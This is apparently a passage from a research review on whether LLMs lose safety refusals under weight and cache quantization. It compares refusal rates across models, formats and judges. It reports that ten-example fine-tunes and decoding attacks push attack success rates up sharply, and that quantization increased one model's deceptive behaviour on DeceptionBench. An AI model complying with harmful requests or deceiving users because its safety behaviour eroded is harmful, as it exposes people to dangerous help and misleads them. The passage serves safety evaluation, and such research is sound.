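With eleven unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about 0.62 in either direction less than one time in twenty. But two of these models are Qwens, two are Yis and three come from Mistral, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if the models were unrelated.

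At 8 bits, the baseline refusal rate predicted very well on both measures how well models kept refusing, but they lost few refusals. Mistral-7B had the largest net loss, six refusals out of 114. At 2 bits, refusal broke down in nearly every model. Gemma-2-9B, which had the highest baseline and lost almost nothing at 4 bits, lost 91.8 percent of its refusals. The baseline was therefore most informative when quantization did the least damage. The margin account can explain this pattern if models with low baselines tend to have a larger share of their refusals near the boundary. As the disturbance grows, the loss depends more on how strongly rounding affects each model.

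In the 4-bit row, models with lower baselines lost more of their refusals, but they also gained new ones, which a count of lost refusals leaves out. Yi-1.5-9B lost 16 of its 141 refusals but refused 26 prompts that it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate rose. Across the eleven models, the link between baseline refusal rate and retained share almost disappears. The invented Models C and D likewise had very different flip rates but nearly equal retained shares.

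The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that Mistral-7B loses 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rises by only 3 percent. That figure comes from AdvBench, where the model refused 328 of 520 prompts at full precision. At 4 bits, it complied with 50 of the prompts it had refused, but it still refused 322 in total, so about 44 prompts it had answered before must have become refusals. The overall refusal rate therefore fell by 1.2 percentage points. The 50 newly answered requests matter to anyone worried about particular prompts, but this change is much milder than the large drops in overall refusal rate that Kadadekar found.

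### Models with the same baseline and very different losses

Qwen-2.5-7B lost most of its refusals after quantization, though its baseline refusal rates were similar to those of models that kept most of theirs. On HarmBench, it initially refused 62.5 percent of requests, within a percentage point of Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-Small-24B. After quantization to 4 bits, Mistral-Small lost 2.0 percent of its refusals, Phi lost 15.8 percent and Qwen lost 85.5 percent. On AdvBench, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B both started with a refusal rate of 99.0 percent, but Gemma lost 0.2 percent of its refusals and Qwen lost 90.3 percent.

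Leaving out Qwen-2.5-7B strengthens the 4-bit correlation between baseline refusal rate and share flipped from −0.72 to −0.86, so the trend among the other ten models is quite strong. But the rule is meant for deciding which models can go untested, and Qwen's AdvBench score would have exempted it from testing.

Qwen may not be a fair test of the rule that a higher refusal rate predicts continued refusal, because rounding its cache damaged the whole model. Its perplexity was 6.5 at full precision, 1,803 with a 6-bit cache and almost 45,000 with a 4-bit one. With the 4-bit cache, it also refused 97.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 4.8 percent. Any ordinary quality check would have caught this before release, so the rule might be more sensible if it required both a high baseline refusal rate and a passed quality check.

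Baseline refusal rate and general damage together are still not enough to predict how much refusal a model loses, as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini show. On AdvBench, Llama refused 93.1 percent of requests and Phi refused 96.9 percent. Measured by perplexity, a 3-bit cache damaged the two models about equally, multiplying Llama's perplexity by 4.8 and Phi's by 4.9. But Llama lost only 1.7 percent of its refusals, while Phi, which had the slightly higher baseline, lost 43.7 percent.

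### The channel-geometry explanation

The researchers attribute these differences to where in the cache each model keeps the information it uses to refuse. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few outlier channels carry much larger numbers than the others. If one scale covers a whole layer, the outliers set the rounding step for every channel, just as the largest weight did for its group in the earlier example.

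Suppose the channels in a layer share one scale, and the widest channel covers a range of 30. Four bits provide sixteen levels, or fifteen steps, so each step is 2. A channel with a range of only 3 then spans one and a half steps and loses most of its detail. With its own scale, its step would be 0.2. A model that carries refusal in narrow channels like this one will lose it to coarse rounding, but finer scales should bring it back. If the model carries refusal in the wide outlier channels instead, giving each channel its own scale changes little, because the shared step already suited them.

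The size of the benefit depends on the variance of the rounding error, which grows with the square of the step. Let R be the range of the widest channel and Rc the range of a channel that matters for refusal. Because the step is proportional to the range, a separate scale reduces the error variance by

1 − (Rc² ÷ R²)

averaged over the channels that matter. For the narrow channel above, this is 1 − 9/900, or 99 percent. For a channel with a range of 27, it is only 19 percent.

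To measure this in refusals, the researchers first quantized one layer at a time to find the layer where rounding flipped the most refusals. They then rounded that layer again with a separate scale for each channel and recorded the percentage drop in flips, which they call the Per-Channel Reduction. It was 100 percent for Gemma-2-9B, 87.5 percent for DeepSeek-7B and 54.5 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B.

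The models also differ in how many layers contribute to the loss of refusals. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 68.8 percent of refusals. Keeping just the first two layers of its cache at 16 bits cut the loss on AdvBench at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than a tenth of refusals when rounded on their own, so protecting one or two would not prevent most of the loss.

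The most telling result for the hypothesis comes from Gemma-2-9B, which lost 92.0 percent of its AdvBench refusals with a 2-bit cache that used one scale per token, but only 2.7 percent when the 2-bit cache used a separate scale for every 64 channels. Both tests used the same model, so its baseline refusal rate could not have predicted which loss would occur.

The number format can also affect refusals at 8 bits. Simulated 8-bit rounding flipped 0.2 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, an 8-bit floating-point cache flipped 7.1 percent in one standard variant and 30.3 percent in another. These floating-point formats flip more refusals because they use some of their bits to cover a wide range, which leaves fewer for precision.

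The geometric account is better at explaining which repairs work than how much refusal each model loses. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B have similar Per-Channel Reductions, 50.0 and 54.5 percent, but lost 5.4 and 90.3 percent of their AdvBench refusals at 4 bits. None of the eleven models had a reduction below 30 percent, where refusal should sit almost entirely in the outliers, so that part of the theory lacks a clear example. Some repair results don't fit the account either. DeepSeek-7B's high score suggested that finer scales would help a great deal, but KIVI, a cache format with separate scales for the key channels, recovered only 22.1 percent of the model's lost refusals at 2 bits.

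In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou go further and attribute the location of refusal to the training a model receives after its initial training on text, rather than to its architecture. If they are right, safety training affects robustness in a way that a refusal rate can't measure. But the effect of this later training is hard to isolate by comparing eleven finished models, since they also differ in size, data and design.

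These cache results only partly apply to weight quantization. Rounding error in the weights is fixed when the model is quantized, while error in the cache depends on the text the model is processing. Outliers are also probably less of a problem in weights, because common formats already give each small group of weights its own scale, much like the fix that worked for Gemma. In Kaya's tests, Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model that collapsed here, had no comparable breakdown after plain 4-bit rounding of its weights. The cache results are good evidence that models with equal baselines can have very different weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how large the losses from a 4-bit weight format will be.

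### A near-zero baseline that gave no protection

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized the weights of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. At full precision, Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.3 percent, an almost perfect score, and Gemma's was 9.2 percent.

Three of their methods fine-tune the model as part of quantization. AQLM fine-tunes it after compression, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while allowing for the rounding, and QLoRA trains a small set of added weights on top of the quantized ones. Chen and colleagues gave each method one of three tiny datasets, with ten examples apiece. The first contained ordinary, harmless conversations. The second contained requests with no toxic content, paired with replies meant to make the model more compliant, and the third contained harmful requests with harmful answers. These are the attack success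 rates afterwards, in percent:

| Method and bits | Llama-2, harmless data | Llama-2, compliance data | Llama-2, harmful data | Gemma, harmless data | Gemma, compliance data | Gemma, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM, 4 | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4 | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| QLoRA, 4 | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| AQLM, 8 | 17.1 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 23.7 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
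| LLM-QAT, 8 | 15.1 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 18.4 | 63.5 | 50.1 |
| QLoRA, 8 | 41.7 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 37.1 | 64.0 | 58.9 |

Llama-2 started with a better score than Gemma but lost more in every row, whichever data the method used. With compliance data or harmful data, it also ended up less safe than Gemma every time. Even with harmless data, QLoRA at 4 bits raised Llama-2's score from 0.3 to 42.3 percent, so a starting score close to zero did not prevent a large loss of safety. Llama-2's retained share was 58 percent, compared with 67 percent for Gemma.

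Rounding probably caused only a small part of the change. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes ordinary rounding error about sixteen times as large, so if rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit builds should have stayed close to their originals. But AQLM with harmless data left Llama-2 at 17.1 percent with 8 bits and 18.5 percent with 4. Fine-tuning is the more likely cause, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened the safety of full-precision models. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with 16-bit models fine-tuned on the same ten examples.

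AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it should come closest to testing the hypothesis, but Chen and colleagues measured it under a decoding attack, which changes the temperature and other sampling settings until the model complies. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rates were 42.4 percent for Llama-2 and 17.9 percent for Gemma. With 8-bit AWQ, they were 39.1 and 17.7 percent. Comparing these rates with the 0.3 and 9.2 percent from the ordinary test would mix the effect of the attack with that of quantization.

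The paper also gives starting points of 29.8 percent for Llama-2 and 9.4 percent for Gemma, apparently for the unquantized models at a temperature of 0.95. If so, the order of the baselines reverses, and Llama-2 is the weaker model under this attack. Llama-2 also loses more at 4 bits, 12.6 points against 8.5, which agrees with the hypothesis. This may be why Chen and colleagues credit Gemma's better result to its stronger safety before quantization, although Gemma scored worse on the ordinary test. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show that the choice of baseline test can determine whether the prediction succeeds.

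No quantization method has proved safest across all models, bit widths and tests, and the ranking can change within a single audit. For Llama-2 at 4 bits, LLM-QAT was safer than AQLM when the data were harmless but less safe when the data encouraged compliance.

### Earlier audits, and two behaviors in one model

The first audits, in 2024, mainly asked whether quantization weakened safety and which formats were worst. Hong and colleagues (2024), as described by Chen and colleagues, examined GPTQ and AWQ across several models. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) studied random changes to prompts, such as deleting characters, and also tested quantization. Storing both the weights and the intermediate results in 8 bits preserved safety, while 4-bit weights with 16-bit intermediate results tended to reduce it, by 10.5 percent in Llama 3. Added safety training and model size both affected safety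 more than quantization did. These results are a reason to test 4-bit builds, but they don't relate each model's loss of safety to how safe it was before quantization.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared several behaviors in the same model, which removes differences between families. At full precision, the model fulfilled 14.67 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and behaved deceptively in 42.67 percent of cases on DeceptionBench. Quantization to 4-bit integers raised the rate of harmful compliance by 4.33 percentage points and the rate of deception by 11.00. The behavior with the weaker baseline worsened more, as the hypothesis would predict if applied to behaviors instead of models.

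An AWQ build of the same model, however, fulfilled 11.00 percent of harmful requests, fewer than the original, while deception still rose by 2.66 points. That build also had the largest drop on an instruction-following test, so it may have complied less partly because it had become worse at following instructions in general.

Across these audits, the answer to whether higher baselines went with smaller losses depends on the measure and the format:

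| Audit | Models | What the researchers quantized | Did higher baselines go with smaller losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Pal | 9 from six families | Weights: GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | The weakest model had the one clear loss |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | 11, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights | Cache only, at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits | By share flipped, at 8 and 4 bits; by retained share, only at 8 |
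| Chen and colleagues, with fine-tuning | 2 | Weights: AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA at 8 and 4 bits | No, the model with the better score lost more |
| Chen and colleagues, under a decoding attack | 2 | Weights: AWQ at 8 and 4 bits | Apparently, if the same attack sets the baseline |
| *Jagged Robustness* | Two behaviors in one model | Weights: 4-bit integers and AWQ | Yes for these two behaviors, but not a comparison of models |

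## A direct check on six models in fifty-one versions

A fair test of claim (b) needs several unrelated models, ordinary rounding of the weights, and losses large enough to compare. Prasad and Pal found only one clear loss, the cache study did not change the weights, and Chen and colleagues combined rounding with fine-tuning. Kadadekar's study comes closer to meeting these requirements.

### How the study worked

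Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B, which range from 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Four of them had seven GGUF versions each, from 16 bits down to Q2_K. The two 7B models had no 16-bit version in Ollama, the program that ran the GGUF files, so their baseline is the 8-bit Q8_0 build. Five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds bring the total to fifty-one versions, including six baselines. Phi-2 has no AWQ build because the quantization software did not support its design. The AWQ and GPTQ builds use 4 bits per weight in groups of 128. They ran in Transformers instead of Ollama, so they differ from the baselines in runtime as well as quantization.

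Every version responded to 220 harmful prompts at temperature 0. Of these, 100 were direct requests from AdvBench and 120 were jailbreak prompts. A keyword detector with about 15 patterns counted the refusals, and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labeled the replies separately.

Most of the figures for individual models come from Banterhearts' *Alignment Robustness Under Quantization* (2026) and *Quality-Safety Correlation Under Quantization* (2026), two technical reports from the same research program. Neither is peer-reviewed. They cover the same runs as Kadadekar's paper, so they add detail to it but no independent support.

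These are the refusal rates by keyword detector, in percent:

| Model | Baseline | Q4_K_M | Q2_K | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 | 90.5 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 94.5 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 | 80.0 | 34.1 | 59.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 | 66.4 | 92.7 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 | – | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 22.3 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

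The AWQ and GPTQ rates for the two 7B models are calculated from published changes and, for Qwen, from published averages over all the models.

The first two rows are evidence against the hypothesis. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B had refusal rates within half a point of each other before quantization, but GPTQ lowered the first model's rate by 68 points and the second's by 19.

### Losses that a quality check would miss

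Kadadekar's main question was whether a build that still writes well can be assumed to be safe. The main measure of quality was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. A build counted as a hidden danger if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition:

| Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, by keyword | Change in refusal, by judge |
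|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

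A tenth build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit. Its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points and its refusal rate fell by 11.4 points, or 8.4 points when scored by the judge.

The AWQ and GPTQ cases are more convincing than the GGUF ones. When refusals are counted by the first judge's labels instead of by keywords, all three GGUF builds lose less than 10 points and would not have qualified. The five AWQ and GPTQ builds with published judge figures still lose between 22 and 44 points. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications, but a new judge can't alter the keyword counts used to measure their refusal losses.

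Banterhearts suggests that text quality improved in some builds because they complied with harmful requests, and that compliant replies are longer and more fluent than refusals. However, the quality scores came from separate prompts, such as summarization and coding tasks. Compliance could explain the higher scores only if the original model had also been refusing some of those ordinary tasks.

This matters for the stricter rule that the cache results suggested, which requires both a high baseline and a passed quality check. With a cutoff of 90 percent by keyword, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B would both have a high enough baseline. The rule would then approve Llama's GPTQ build, which would pass the quality check but lost more refusals than any other build in the study. It would reject Qwen's GPTQ build, which lost far fewer refusals, because its BERTScore fell by about 7 points (a figure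 that also follows from the published averages).

### The prediction under GPTQ

GPTQ is the best place to test claim (b), since all six models have a GPTQ build and all six lost a noticeable number of refusals. These figures use the keyword counts:

| Model | Baseline refusal rate | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | 68.2 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 18.6 | 80% |
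| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | 47.7 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | 20.9 | 73% |
| Phi-2 | 58.6% | 55.5 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 12.3 | 48% |

Neither Kadadekar nor Banterhearts calculated a correlation between baseline and loss. The ones given here are this reference's own arithmetic from the published rates.

The rank correlation between baseline and points lost is +0.49, so models with higher baselines tended to lose more points, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The correlation between baseline and retained share is +0.09, which is practically no relationship.

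Six models are too few to settle the matter. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, and these two are only +0.49 and +0.09. Small changes in the data also shift them considerably. Leaving out Mistral-7B changes the first to +0.10 and the second to +0.30. Llama-3.2-1B refused 206 of the 220 prompts at baseline and Qwen2.5-7B refused 205. If two of those replies had gone the other way, the two models would have swapped ranks, and the correlations would have been +0.26 and +0.31.

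Models with higher refusal rates before quantization may have a modest advantage, but any such advantage is not dependable among these models. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest initial rate and kept only about a quarter of its refusals.

### Why points and shares give different answers

A model's refusal rate cannot fall by more points than it started with, so Mistral-7B, which started at 23.6 percent, could not have matched Llama-3.2-1B's loss of 68 points. If GPTQ had removed exactly half of every model's refusals, Llama would have lost 47 points and Mistral 12. The correlation between baseline refusal rate and points lost would then have been +1, even though all six models were equally fragile. The actual correlation of +0.49 is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

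Retained share avoids this problem. Mistral lost the fewest points of the six, but those 12 points were more than half of its refusals.

For the AWQ builds, the choice of measure determines whether the result favours the hypothesis. Across the five models that have an AWQ build, the baseline refusal rate has a correlation of +0.40 with points lost, which counts against the hypothesis, and +0.40 with retained share, which counts in its favour. Both correlations come from the same ten refusal rates. Neither is significant, because with five models only a perfect correlation would be.

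### Noise that enters twice

Both measures are also vulnerable to chance error in the measured baseline. Researchers use the baseline both to rank the models and to calculate the loss, so an error in it affects both sides of the comparison.

Imagine three models that are identical in truth. Each refuses 80 percent of harmful prompts before quantization and 70 percent afterwards. The baseline test happens to give one of them a result that is 5 points too high and another a result that is 5 points too low:

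| Model | True baseline | Measured baseline | Rate after quantization | Apparent loss | Apparent retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 82% |
| F | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 88% |
| G | 80% | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 93% |

Now the higher the baseline, the larger the loss and the smaller the retained share, and measurement error alone produces this pattern. It biases both measures against the hypothesis, so noisy baselines could hide a real advantage for models that refuse more.

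This matters more when the models' refusal rates are close together. With 220 prompts, a refusal rate near 80 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The six keyword baselines run from 24 to 94 percent, so noise of that size can change the order of models with similar rates but not the whole ranking. The problem would be much worse in a study of ten well-trained models that all refuse between 92 and 98 percent, the range where a developer would most like to use the rule.

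Splitting the prompts would remove most of the artifact. Researchers could rank the models by their refusal rate before quantization on one half of the prompts, then use only the other half to measure how much quantization lowers that rate. A chance error in the first half would then not affect the measured drop.

### Baselines near 100 percent

The judge's labels reveal another limit of the baseline rate. These are the refusal rates by judge, in percent:

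| Model | Baseline | Q4_K_M | Q2_K | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 96.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 | – | – |
| Phi-2 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 79.1 | – | 41.9 |

Both Llama models have a perfect baseline, but under GPTQ the smaller one lost 44 points and the larger one 22. The baseline can't rank models that all have the top score, however much their refusal margins differ. Harder prompts would separate their scores, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of prompts.

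Phi-2's baseline refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. Its overall rate of 58.6 percent by keyword makes it look weakly trained. But in a separate analysis of how the models word their refusals, Banterhearts lists a fall of 90 points for Phi-2 under GPTQ. The changes in that analysis are all whole numbers, so they appear to come from the 100 AdvBench prompts alone. If so, Phi-2 refused at least 90 of those direct requests before quantization, and its low overall rate would come from the jailbreak prompts, of which it refused at most 39 in 120. A developer who tested only direct requests would have placed Phi-2 among the strong models, yet GPTQ removed nearly all of those refusals.

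In the same analysis, Phi-2's refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 19 points in Q2_K, while its overall refusal rate fell by less than 4. It must therefore have refused about 11 more jailbreak prompts than before, which offset most of the AdvBench drop in the overall rate.

### When the keyword detector and the judge disagree

Mistral-7B refuses 23.6 percent of harmful prompts according to the keyword detector, by far the lowest rate of any model in the study, and 91.3 percent according to the judge. A rule that requires testing quantized builds only when the original model refuses less than 90 percent of harmful prompts would therefore require testing Mistral-7B's builds if the rate came from the detector, but not if it came from the judge.

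The gap exists mostly because Mistral often opens with phrases the detector does not recognize, such as "I must clarify that I". The gap was between 64 and 71 points in every GGUF version, so quantization did not cause it.

In other models, the gap changed with quantization, which is a bigger problem when measuring losses. Llama-3.2-1B in Q2_K lost 57 points by keyword, one of the largest losses in the study, but only 2 by judge. Across all the models, the two methods agreed on 84 percent of AdvBench replies at 16 bits but only 63 percent in Q2_K. Part of any measured loss can therefore come from a change in how often the detector makes mistakes.

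Banterhearts attributes this to damaged models wording their refusals in less standard ways and producing garbled text. A garbled reply contains none of the detector's phrases, but a judge may call it a refusal because it gives no harmful help. Phi-2's refusal rate by judge rose from 70 to 79 percent in Q2_K, which Banterhearts attributes to garbled replies.

The true refusal rates probably lie between the judge's and the detector's. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Gemma, the first judge, on 91 percent of AdvBench labels and 86 percent of jailbreak labels. Most of the disagreement was over 371 replies that Gemma labeled partial refusals and Claude labeled compliance, because they gave harmful content along with a disclaimer. Kaya's hand labels also showed that a judge had missed harmful replies. A judge that makes this error overstates refusal, while the detector understates it. Nobody labeled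 these replies by hand, so it is unclear which error is larger for any given model.

The Llama models' perfect baselines seem to come from one judge and their AWQ and GPTQ rates from another. Qwen 2.5 7B judged the first group of GGUF runs, and Gemma later relabeled only the 7B models from that group. If the second judge was stricter, the losses would look larger than they were. The keyword detector stayed the same throughout and also showed large losses in the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so the change of judge is unlikely to explain all of them.

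Repeating the correlations for other builds shows how little survives a change of method:

| Build | Points lost, by keyword | Retained share, by keyword | Points lost, by judge | Retained share, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the hypothesis predicts | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Q4_K_M | −0.14 | +0.71 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| Q2_K | +0.71 | −0.49 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| AWQ | +0.40 (5 models) | +0.40 (5 models) | – | – |
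| GPTQ | +0.49 | +0.09 | +0.11 (4 models) | +0.11 (4 models) |

The strongest support for the hypothesis in the study is a correlation of +0.71 for Q4_K_M, using retained share by keyword. The judge's labels give −0.55 for the same six builds. Neither figure deserves much weight, because no model's refusal rate, as labeled by the judge, changed by more than 3 points in Q4_K_M, so the ranking mostly reflects a handful of replies. For Q2_K, the keyword counts go clearly against the hypothesis, while the judge's labels show no relationship.

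Banterhearts lists judge-scored refusal rates under GPTQ for only four models, too few for a rank correlation to be significant even if their order is perfect. Kadadekar's summary gives the largest judge-scored change under GPTQ as 51.4 points. None of the four listed models changed that much, so the figure must belong to Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. Both started above 91 percent on the judge's scoring, so a model with a high baseline lost more than half of its refusals. Whatever the other model's loss was, the rank correlation across all six would lie between −0.32 and +0.35 for points lost, and between −0.23 and +0.43 for the share of refusals retained.

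### A rising refusal rate

Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate, measured by keyword, rises from 76.4 percent at 16 bits to 95.0 percent in Q3_K_S and 92.7 percent in Q2_K. If these figures are taken at face value, the model seems to become safer when its weights are quantized more coarsely, with a refusal rate in Q2_K that is 121 percent of its 16-bit rate.

According to the judge, the model refused every harmful prompt in every GGUF version, so its refusal rate could not have risen by that measure. Heavy rounding most likely changed the wording of its refusals to phrases that the detector recognizes. The 10-point fall in Q4_K_M was probably also a change in wording, but to phrases that the detector misses, since the judge found no lost refusals there.

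A real increase in refusals could be a sign of damage, because a damaged model can start to refuse harmless requests as well, as Qwen-2.5-7B did with a 4-bit cache. Kadadekar's prompts don't directly test for this. The study flagged over-refusal only when text quality fell by at least 5 points and the refusal rate rose by at least 5, and no build met both conditions. Llama-3.2-3B in Q3_K_S came close, as its BERTScore fell 3.9 points. Its coherence score also fell substantially at both low-bit levels, which suggests damage rather than improved safety.

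### Screening builds by how they refuse

Kadadekar proposes another way to decide which builds need a full safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures how far the wording of a model's refusals has drifted from the original. It combines changes in four features:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that occur only once
- the entropy of the openings
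- the average length of a refusal

The index is a weighted sum of the feature changes. Each change is scaled from 0 to 1 across the study's builds, and its weight is based on how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals.

Refusal wording changed in the builds that lost the most refusals. Llama-3.2-1B usually opened its refusals with "I can't assist with", but its GPTQ build favoured "I can't fulfill that". Across the forty-five quantized builds, those with a larger increase in the share of one-off openings tended to lose more refusals (the two changes had a correlation of −0.78). Some of this correlation may be circular, because refusals were counted by keyword and new wording alone can register as a loss.

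With a cutoff of 0.10, the index put 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group and flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous builds for testing. The share of one-off openings alone flagged nine of the ten. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs on these same builds and warns that the index would need to be recalibrated for other models. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but this does not test the choice of features or cutoffs.

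Measurements inside the models were less useful. Kadadekar compared the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions by first-token entropy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and the internal direction associated with refusal, but none of these distinguished the dangerous builds from the rest. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless builds, so it could not predict which models would lose their refusals.

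The index also saves less work than the baseline rule would, because to calculate it, a developer has to run harmful prompts on the quantized model and collect the refusals. The developer could then just count those refusals.

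## Experiments that change the rounding error and keep the model

Different kinds of rounding can affect the same model's refusals very differently, as the two 2-bit caches of Gemma-2-9B showed. To examine this for rounded weights, Kaya replaced each model's real rounding error with artificial errors of the same size.

### Two tests and an 8-bit comparison

Kaya studied three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main build of each used plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 weights. In the forced-start test, each model received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of its reply prefilled. In the free-start test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its reply from the beginning. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

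Both versions of a model answered every prompt, so the analysis could set aside prompts where both answers received the same label. The statistical test uses the remaining prompts to check whether more labels changed in one direction than chance would produce.

The 8-bit builds gave a baseline for ordinary instability. They changed up to 10 percent of labels, though the changes largely cancelled out, and only 8, 35 and 7 percent of their forced-start replies matched the original's text exactly. The 4-bit builds changed 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 percent of labels. Llama's 4-bit build changed no more labels than random sampling does. Two sampled runs of the same 16-bit weights differed on 18.9 percent of prompts, and a 16-bit and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4 percent.

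Other 8-bit methods may be less suitable for this purpose. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights using LLM.int8(), which rounds intermediate results as well as weights. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 10.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than it did at 16 bits. The answers also depended on which prompts the software processed together. In each of six models, rearranging these batches changed at least 57 percent as many multiple-choice answers as quantization did.

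### Two shifts in opposite directions

These are the rates at which Kaya's 16-bit models gave replies the judge rated harmful, and the changes in percentage points at 4 bits. The first two tests use the same requests.

| Model | No forced start, 16-bit | Change | Forced start, 16-bit | Change | Jailbreak prompts, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | +2.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
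| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | −2.0 | 30.6% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | +0.2 | 10.5% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Two of the main tests showed a clear shift. With a forced start, 68 prompts drew a harmful reply from only the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, and 33 drew one from only the original. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama's compliance fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent, with 54 prompts switching from compliance to non-compliance and 13 switching the other way.

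The hypothesis fails on the requests without a forced start, which are the closest to an ordinary safety test. Llama complied most often at 16 bits but was the only model to comply less after quantization. These changes were only a few percentage points, and Llama's was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Kaya's own labels give a shift of +19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, three times the judge's figure, but most of that estimate depends on a few replies. Kaya labeled every pair on which the judge's two labels differed, plus 50 random pairs on which they matched. In the first group, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 pairs and only the original reply in 9, which accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from the random pairs, where each pair that the judge labeled harmless on both sides represents about 16 prompts. The 95 percent interval is therefore wide, from 6.0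 to 33.4 points, so the direction of the shift is well supported but its size remains uncertain.

The judge probably understated the shift. Abbas and colleagues show that if a judge makes errors at the same rates on both builds, then

measured change = (s + c − 1) × true change

where s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and c is the share of harmless replies that it labels correctly. From Kaya's figures, s is about 0.49 and c about 0.96, so the judge's 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14.

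On the 200 jailbreak prompts that Kaya used for development, Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often at 4 bits. On 400 held-out prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction.

### Over-refusal in the Llama build

A build that complies with fewer jailbreaks may also refuse more harmless requests. Kaya tested this with 250 plainly safe XSTest prompts and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.5 to 15.2 percent on the jailbreak-style requests but barely changed on the XSTest prompts, going from 17.2 to 16.8 percent.

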